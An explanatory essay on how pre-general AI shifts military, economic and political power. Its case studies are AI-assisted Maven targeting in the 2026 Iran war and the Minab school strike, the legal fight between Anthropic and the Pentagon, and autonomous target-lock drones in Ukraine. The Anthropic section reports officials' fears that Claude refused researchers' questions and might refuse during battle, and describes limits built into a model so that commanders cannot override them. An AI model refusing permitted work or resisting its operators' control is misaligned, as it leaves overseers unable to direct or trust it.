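# How weak AI could change military, economic and political power before general AI exists

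## What weak AI is and how it could matter before general systems exist

Weak AI is any artificial intelligence system that falls short of a general system, which most writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI. A general system would do essentially all cognitive work, from accounting to law to laboratory research, at expert level without human help. Much of the writing on extreme risks from AI starts from the point when such a system exists. By then, weaker systems may already have changed who holds power, how likely wars are, what a small group can do and how seriously governments take AI.

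Weak AI can be capable despite its name. Some weak AI is narrow, which means engineers build it for one kind of task, such as reading number plates at a car park barrier or picking out vehicles in satellite images. Other weak AI consists of general-purpose models, usually large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then attempt many kinds of task. An office worker can ask the same assistant to draft a letter, repair a spreadsheet and plan a holiday. The assistant will do some of these better than others, and that unevenness separates it from a general system.

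The strategic landscape is who holds military, economic and political power, what each actor can do to the others, and what each believes about AI. For two supermarkets in a town, the equivalent is which shop has more cash, whether either could undercut the other for a year, and whether the owners expect a discount chain to open next spring. Beliefs matter because owners who expect the chain may cut their prices before it opens.

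The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend. If a five-pound tool opens every lock on the street and a better lock costs two hundred pounds, burglars have the advantage. Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), measures the balance for a given goal. The goal matters because a tool that makes burglary cheap may not help someone who wants to occupy the house.

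Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. If a home cook's soufflés rise seven times in ten with an AI assistant's advice and six times in ten with a cookbook, the uplift is one soufflé in ten. How the cook would do with no help doesn't matter, because without the AI the cook would still have the cookbook. Existing tools are easy to overlook when the task is hacking or making a weapon, so any claim about AI's effect needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system.

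### Where the leading models of late 2026 stand

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its executives suggested that the model could mark the moment when AI equals human capabilities, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and posted that "AGI has arrived", adding that 400,000 of the processors his company sells were coming online next.

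Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an AI engineer pointed out that OpenAI had stopped short of calling Astra AGI, and that there is no agreed test for AGI. The first point is only partly fair, because executives who say a model could mark the arrival of AGI invite people to conclude that it does.

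According to the engineer's article, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, where OpenAI's previous model scored 78.5%. But Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls such systems "jagged AGI" because they are superhuman in some domains and unreliable in others. Astra and its rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, score nearly the same on several tests. In practice, according to the same article, Fable tends to write code that is closer to ready for use, while Astra is better at operating a computer through a long series of steps. The engineer attributed this difference to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. If so, what a model can do depends partly on who built its harness and how well they built it.

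Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In 2018, Dafoe used "AGI" to mean AI that can reason broadly across domains, and he noted that such a system could in principle reason less well than an adult human. Astra plausibly meets that definition. The stricter definition requires doing essentially every kind of expert work without help, and Astra probably doesn't meet it as long as users have to check its output. Under the stricter definition, Astra, Fable and their competitors are general-purpose models and therefore weak AI, even though such a model can solve almost every problem in a test like FrontierMath.

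### Three kinds of effect

Weak AI can shift the balance of power by giving one state, firm or group an ability that its rivals lack or can match only with more resources. Dafoe listed several things to watch, including the security of nuclear retaliation, the offence-defence balance, the stability of a crisis once it has begun, and how well states can predict one another's future strength. He thought that belief alone could have a large effect, because governments that come to see AI as decisive may take over its development and spend heavily on a race, whether or not the ability they fear exists yet.

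Incidents can also make AI risk easier to see. Dafoe asked when various actors might have their "AI Sputnik" moments. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress when Sputnik went up in 1957. Eisenhower's administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant. Within months, the public reaction had redirected American technology policy and led to the creation of ARPA, the defence research agency now called DARPA. An incident can therefore change policy even if it teaches experts nothing new, and the resulting policy may not fit the danger.

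Weak AI can also increase misuse or conflict. It may let people carry out attacks they could not have managed before, or give states more occasions to fight and less time to de-escalate.

A single event can do all of this. Suppose a militia releases two hundred cheap drones that find their own targets, and in one night they destroy a third of a neighbouring state's parked combat aircraft. The neighbour has lost an advantage that took decades to build. Legislators around the world who had never thought about autonomous weapons see the footage and demand a law to control them. Meanwhile, other armed groups order the same parts. One effect may also limit another, if the law comes in time to stop these groups from copying the attack.

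Daniel Kokotajlo included autonomous weapons in a June 2020 list on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He wrote that they could change the balance of power between nations and lead to more, or fewer, wars or terrorist attacks. He added that they might turn public opinion against AI more broadly because they are an early, visible and controversial use of it.

### How the question developed

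The first question, raised in Dafoe's 2018 agenda, is whether powerful AI abilities will arrive together. He reasoned that if progress at some point becomes sudden and broad, nearly all of them would arrive at once, and most work on the order in which they appear would be wasted. That could happen if many tasks depend on one shared ability, if a single missing input is holding up everything else, or if AI begins to speed up AI research. But he also noted that technology usually advances gradually, in pieces and unevenly. If AI does the same, some transformative abilities will arrive long before others.

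Developments in the eight years since then partly support each side. Dafoe described the systems of 2018 as narrow, vastly better than people at some games but unable to answer what look like simple common-sense questions. The language models that followed can answer such questions, translate and write programs, all from one broad method of training, which looks much like a shared ability. But they do these things to very different standards. The period before general systems has so far included broad but uneven models as well as single-purpose tools.

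Researchers already disagreed about whether narrow tools would still matter much once general systems exist. The AI researcher Yann LeCun believed that narrow defensive systems would beat general ones because they specialise. Dafoe observed that the same reasoning applies to narrow systems built for attack. He also saw a practical reason to study the period before general systems exist, because autonomous weapons, AI-assisted hacking and political influence campaigns often look like smaller versions of later problems, and solutions to them might carry over.

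Dafoe called AI "transformative" if it could radically change welfare, wealth or power. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy set a much higher bar, requiring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To show how high that is, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Open Philanthropy's definition depends only on the size of the effect, so an AI need not be general to meet it. But an AI that changed war as much as the atomic bomb did might not qualify.

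Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three levels of transformative AI. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI causes such change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI causes it across most of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI shifts the measures of human progress themselves, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They thought that the AI of their day could reach the narrow level through wider use alone, and they named surveillance and drone swarms as candidates.

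In their view, whether surveillance lets authoritarian governments suppress dissent permanently depends more on politics than on technology. They also left open whether the levels come in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead to broader change, at least not directly, and a radical change might come without a smaller one first as a warning. Governments may therefore not get the chance to learn from weak AI before larger changes arrive. Irreversibility is also hard to judge in recent cases, since a weapon that dominates a battlefield this year may be countered next year.

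Kokotajlo compiled a broad list of 47 changes that could come before AGI. He complained that people tend to imagine AGI appearing in a world like the present one, although almost everyone he had talked to expected important changes first. One reader replied that he saw no strong reason to assume any. Some entries concern power, such as chip production that depends on a handful of places, better espionage, stronger surveillance and a large war. Others concern what people believe, such as a "harbinger" that convinces at least a relevant minority that AGI is near, or a "warning shot", which is a convincing real-world case of an AI system failing to do what its makers intended. Kokotajlo added that disillusionment could follow if attention to AGI rises and AGI does not arrive soon afterwards.

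He called the exercise a speculative brainstorm with a low bar for relevance, so inclusion on the list is evidence of very little. He and Asya Bergal also built a button that generated a random future using the probabilities a user gave each entry. It treated the entries as independent, which he admitted was a major limitation. One event can affect others. For example, a large war would bring more military AI, and a bad accident would change what governments fund.

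Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, put the connections in. An existential risk, in the definition they took from the philosopher Toby Ord, is one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A risk factor need not destroy that potential by itself, but it makes a catastrophe likelier or the response to one weaker. They then traced causal paths from AI that already existed or was close to deployment:

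- Rivalry between states over AI can become an arms race, in which developers cut corners on safety and governments neglect other dangers. It can also raise the chance of a great-power war, and with it the use of nuclear or biological weapons.
- AI surveillance can help to make a repressive government permanent.
- Recommendation systems on social media can spread falsehoods and harden divisions, and a public that cannot agree on the facts responds badly to a pandemic or to climate change.
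- Someone with malicious intent can use AI directly to help design a pathogen.

Cyberattacks appear in their scheme only as something that worsens relations between states. They ranked those relations as the effect most worth studying, because tension between states acts on five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. They rightly called such conclusions highly uncertain, since counting arrows in a diagram gives a weak link the same weight as a strong one. They also set aside the ways in which AI might reduce risk. They established that there are ways for harm from weak AI to lead to catastrophe, but estimating how much it would contribute requires studying specific cases.

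### Accident, misuse and structure

Researchers often sort the causes of a shift in power, a visible incident or a wider conflict into accidents, misuse and structure, a division from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), *Thinking About Risks From AI*. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly when they act maliciously, as with a forged video meant to disrupt politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories focus attention on the last link in the causal chain, the machine that failed or the person who abused it. They added structure, which covers harm from how a technology changes the situation in which everybody acts, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

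Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, the railways worked as planned, but this constraint helped start and spread a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

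The AI counterpart they describe concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If AI helped one state track a rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost them. AI could therefore make war more likely even if the war itself involved no AI systems.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the causes of risk by what would have to change to reduce it. Misuse risk falls if a malicious person has different motives or loses access to the technology. Accident risk falls if an engineer is more careful or competent. Structural risk stays about the same even if any one person behaves differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

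An apparent accident can have structural causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A regulator can relieve such pressure within a country, but no equivalent authority exists between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described the result when he said that America would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it at an operational disadvantage.

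The labels have critics. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that "accident" and "structural" differ over blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas he takes "structural" to imply that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber crash looks like an accident by his usage, with Uber at fault, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to illustrate structural causes. Both descriptions are accurate, and an investigator can ask of any event what the system did that nobody wanted, whether anyone meant harm, and what pressures would have pushed other people in the same position to do the same.

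## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American part began as an air and missile campaign called Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, used an AI-enabled system called Maven to pick many of its targets. Maven's speed may have given the United States an advantage that Iran could not match. It may also have contributed to the deaths of more than a hundred children at a primary school on the first day. Whether either claim is true depends on what the software did and what the people working with it did.

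### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as narrow AI. The Pentagon used image recognition to search drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Much of such footage shows nothing of interest, so a program that marks the few minutes with a truck in them saves an analyst hours of viewing. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since built the tool into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the work between detecting a possible target and attacking it.

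Suppose that an Iranian crew parks a radar truck behind a warehouse and switches it on. Going by public descriptions, the system would deal with the truck roughly like this:

1. Maven collects the traces that the truck leaves. The radar's signal gives a rough position, a satellite image shows a vehicle near the same spot, and an intercepted call mentions a unit. Image recognition does its work here, when a program trained on labelled pictures marks the shape as a probable radar vehicle. Maven then puts everything on one map.
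2. An officer asks for a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries. Maven produces a list and ranks it by strategic importance. Klare links this ability to the addition of a language model, Anthropic's Claude.
3. Maven finds the friendly unit best placed to hit the truck and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. Ordinary software can do much of this by comparing distances, fuel and weapon loads, and public accounts do not credit a language model with it in particular.
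4. People review the target. American doctrine gives parts of this job to intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. A commander approves the strike and a crew launches it.
5. Damage reports come back. The system reviews them and writes a new list within minutes, again with the help of the language model. If the missile hit the warehouse and the truck drove away, the truck goes back on the list.

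Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for all this. He called the change revolutionary, though he was speaking at a conference held by the company that sells Maven.

Maven operates between the incoming intelligence and the human review, according to Bloomberg's investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Unlike a drone that steers itself onto a target, it doesn't launch anything by itself. But if the intelligence is wrong, the mistake looks to reviewers like any other entry on a ranked list.

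Maven gained language models late in its history. Klare dates Claude's addition to late 2024, while Anthropic has told a court that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also connected Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Maven therefore combines narrow AI with general-purpose models, and the two make different kinds of mistakes. An image recogniser may mistake a bus for a missile launcher, while a language model may summarise a report confidently but incorrectly.

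### How much of the tempo AI explains

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at about 6,000 by 12 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days. After the first day, the average was roughly 420 targets a day for twelve days, then 280 a day for the next twenty-five.

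The pace of strikes fell as the war went on. If writing target lists had been the main limit, Maven should have kept the pace up, because it can write new lists in minutes. The fall fits better with limits that Maven does little to ease, such as the supply of missiles and the shrinking number of targets worth hitting.

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of a much faster start, with about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. By the Pentagon's count, that would leave only about 1,000 for the following eight or nine days. A drop that sharp is possible but unlikely, and the claim about Grok needs better support before anyone relies on it. They also mention the Pentagon's goal of generating up to 1,000 targets an hour, which isn't evidence of the rate during the war.

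The best-supported claim about speed comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the school strike, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said that staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of an operation, and that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. This made one part of the process much faster, but the total time from first sighting a target to striking it did not necessarily fall by as much.

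Earlier American campaigns show how much the military could strike without tools such as language models. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft attacked about 150 separate targets in the first 24 hours, according to David Deptula, one of the campaign's planners. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force's tally, *Operation Iraqi Freedom: By the Numbers*, recorded 19,898 aim points struck in about a month. That is about 660 a day, nearly double the average of about 340 in the Iran war.

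The comparison is rough because one target, such as an airfield, may contain a dozen aim points. Also, more than three-quarters of the aim points in 2003 were battlefield aim points, which pilots attacked to support ground troops or found on their own while patrolling an assigned area. The other 4,300 or so averaged about 140 a day. The Iran campaign had no invading army to support, so most of its targets probably came from lists. If so, planners in 2026 got through listed targets at more than twice the rate of 2003.

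AI doesn't explain all of that increase either. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs dropped in 1991 were guided, and the same fleet can attack far more places when each takes one guided missile instead of a dozen unguided bombs. The Pentagon's fact sheet for Epic Fury lists three types of heavy bomber, two types of stealth fighter, aircraft carriers, destroyers and rocket artillery. Those forces limited how fast the US could strike. Maven probably helped staff keep them supplied with targets, which would have taken more people or more days in 2003.

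### The Minab school strike

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Even by the lowest count, no American targeting error this century has killed more children. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of one of the teachers. Other accounts put the toll above 170.

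The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful force in Iran's military and politics. Commercial satellite images clearly contradicted that listing. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

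At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database that targeting staff used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials worked from satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the images from 2018, unless the officials saw a building but did not know what it was.

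The neglect went well beyond one record, according to a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst interviewed in a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey discuss. He said the rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, but analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and updated even those far too slowly. He said analysts routinely warned their superiors, who found the state of the database acceptable. This is one man's testimony, though it is consistent with what happened to the Minab record.

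In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left little time to settle the targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the site. These teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten members to one.

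That person could not have checked the whole list in any case, because a thousand sites at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or nearly a week of nonstop work. Commanders had also chosen to leave the team out of the planning. It is unclear whether the team's usual checks would have raised doubts about the school.

Investigators also found that some personnel at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it remains unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for what goes into Maven, but added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

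After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff had wrongly believed that they already had such a check, and Palantir was able to build it, at least in part, within months. Better software might therefore have saved the school, though the strike also shows the danger of trusting the software.

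The US government has admitted little. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American, and Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Yet on 14 July President Trump told Fox News he doubted that anyone could ever establish the facts of the strike.

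In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

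The Pentagon's full report had been nearly complete for months by then. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that it would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. In late November there was still no official explanation, according to an account from *The Atlantic* relayed in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

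Almost everything known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials describing a document that the public cannot read. They have not said whether a language model ranked the school or Maven copied an old database entry onto a new list. The public also does not know who approved the strike, how long that person looked at the file, or what the screen showed.

### Automation bias and human error

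Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that this bias could reduce the approval of targets to a formality.

Woodcock and Dorsey take the argument furthest. They say the public has asked too narrow a question in asking whether an AI mistook a school for a base, because AI can contribute to such a strike without making a mistake itself. In their view, AI increases the number of decisions and cuts the time for each, and its fluent output hides where each item came from. Officers then spend their time ratifying entries when they should be questioning them. Woodcock and Dorsey defend the delays and handovers of a slower process, which planners call friction, because they give people a chance to doubt a target.

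They also note that international humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If armies get used to approving hundreds of targets a day, the amount of checking that counts as feasible may shrink, and deaths that once looked reckless may start to look like reasonable mistakes.

Officials gave the opposite account within two weeks of the strike, telling the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blaming "human error in wartime". Much of the evidence supports them. People failed to update the record, filed the analyst's warning where no targeting officer would see it, cut the civilian-harm teams and ordered a thousand strikes in a day.

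Such errors also happened before Maven had language models. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps and databases that still listed the embassy at its former address. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Stale or mistaken intelligence can lead to deaths without AI, so it is hard to say that Maven was necessary for the deaths at Minab.

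But the label "human error" is too broad, because one of the errors that investigators described, misplaced trust in Maven, could not have happened without Maven. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's category of structural risk fits the case better than accident or misuse. On the available evidence, the software did what its contract required and nobody intended to hit a school. An order to move quickly, a tool that made that speed possible, and less checking together made this kind of mistake more likely, whichever officers were on duty.

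It is hard to estimate how much more likely Maven made the strike on the school. Without Maven, a hurried staff given the same order to hit a thousand targets would have worked from the same bad record. They might have produced a shorter list, which might or might not have included the school. With Maven and a full civilian-harm team, a reviewer with ten minutes and a recent photograph would have had a fair chance of noticing the football pitch. The staffing cuts and the deadline probably mattered more than the software, although the software made the deadline look achievable.

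Minab and Lamerd are two strikes out of more than 13,000 targets, and reporters have documented damage to other civilian sites. Without a full count of wrongful strikes in this war and a comparable count from an earlier one, nobody can say whether AI-assisted targeting goes wrong more or less often per target than the older method. If the error rate stayed the same, a faster campaign would still kill more civilians per day.

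### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon gets its best language models from private companies, and in the same weeks it was in a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had been asking since September 2025 for the right to "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

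The dispute escalated just before the war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from any business with it. On 6 March, a week into the war with Iran, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

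The government's case is partly about democratic control. AFPI, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no such power over a software firm. The government was also concerned about reliability, and officials feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to a potential operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms.

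Anthropic answered that it had stated its two limits openly, that Congress wrote the law to target hostile foreign actors, and that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported the company's argument that the defence secretary gains "virtually unchecked power" over contractors if the government can treat any supplier that insists on a contract term as a security risk. The government could have declined to renew the contract, but it went much further and told other firms to cut their ties with Anthropic.

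The courts split because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The first defines such a risk as something an "adversary" might do, while the second, a 2018 procurement act, covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. In August Judge Rita Lin rejected the designation under the first law. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis to think it would sabotage its model.

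On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would fail to do a job it was meant to do. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

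Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). At the end of November, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocked the wider ban.

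So far the state has had the advantage over Anthropic. It could drop the company because others sell models of similar ability, and OpenAI was among those that took over the work. But on 11 September, six months after the removal order, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last classified work was only then about to move. Six months is a long time in a war, and a supplier inside military systems has some leverage until it is replaced.

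The Pentagon may not have won on principle either. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits are close to the ones Anthropic refused to give up. If OpenAI's description is right, the dispute may have been over who interprets the limits and whether a company can build them into a model so that commanders can't override them. The government's advantage also depends on competition, because its threat to replace a company would be empty if no other company could supply a good enough model.

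### Effect on the balance of power

By November Hegseth was saying that Iran was in its weakest position for a very long time, according to Gulf News' *Hegseth*. American forces had done enormous damage with comparatively few American deaths, officially 23, and more than 850 wounded. But the United States could also have badly damaged Iran's military in 2016, before Maven, because it already had bombers, carriers and cruise missiles, and Iran lacked a comparable air force, as it still does.

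Maven changed the staff work, which matters most to a country that already owns the satellites to find targets and the missiles to hit them. A poorer state that copied the software could rank targets but not reach them. Money mattered more than AI in this war, since the Pentagon put the cost of operations and munitions at $48 billion and asked Congress for another $67 billion.

Faster targeting didn't settle the war politically either. Being able to refresh a target list in minutes does little to help decide what Iran would have to concede. In November, mediators were still trying to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes.

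In this war, then, a richer state mostly used an advantage it already had, somewhat faster and with fewer people checking. The war is weak evidence about wars between equals, because Iran did not have comparable missiles and satellites. If both sides did, the side that updated its target list first might destroy the other's launchers before they moved or fired, and minutes saved by software could decide which side kept its arsenal.

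## Cheap autonomous drones in Ukraine

Maven helped a rich state choose targets for weapons it already owned. In Ukraine, which has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022, the AI often runs on the weapon itself, and the weapon may cost no more than a phone. If such drones let a poorer country hold off a richer one, weak AI could shift power away from the states that now have the most. But most drones in this war still have a human pilot, and cheap piloted drones would have changed the fighting without any AI, so the effects of cheap drones and of AI need separate evidence.

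### How a drone finishes its flight alone

The standard attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and steers over a radio link. According to Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, most drones on both sides in 2024 were remotely piloted and depended completely on that link.

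A jammer breaks the link by broadcasting noise on the drone's frequencies. It has an advantage over the pilot because it sits near the target. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres away, the noise is 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's commands when it reaches the drone. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact.

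Onboard image tracking, which soldiers call target lock, guides the drone through those last seconds. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the picture is still good. Software on the drone stores what the marked patch looks like, finds the best match in each new camera frame, and adjusts the motors to keep the drone pointed at it. The tracking works without a radio link and doesn't need much intelligence. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, described such AI as a system that compares images and adjusts the controls, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

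VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the village of Borysivka on a warehouse where a Russian drone crew was sheltering. Two pilots tried first, but jamming brought down both their drones. A third pilot used a Bumblebee, a drone with target lock. He locked it onto the warehouse and flipped a switch, and the drone dived. It lost contact with him near the ground but still hit the outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone, though the pilot expected the Russians to move.

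Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Some unspool a thin glass fibre behind them that carries video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The fibre adds weight and can snag, but even without onboard guidance, Ukraine would still have had some drones that could get through.

### Tracking, choosing and swarming

People often use "autonomous drone" for three very different things: a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked, a drone that chooses what to attack, and a swarm. In a swarm, drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves, so when one hits a truck, the others move on to the next.

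Target lock was in regular use by August 2026, when Zhluktenko said many Ukrainian drones had it. Long-range drones also navigate without satellite signals. They compare roads, rivers and other features below them with stored satellite images, as Ukraine's defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

It is harder to establish how often a machine chooses the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's report for the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not locate, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Zhluktenko said people still played a significant part in every system in use, above all in choosing the target. But an expert interviewed by UNN said AI helps select and recognise targets in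 practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units publicise.

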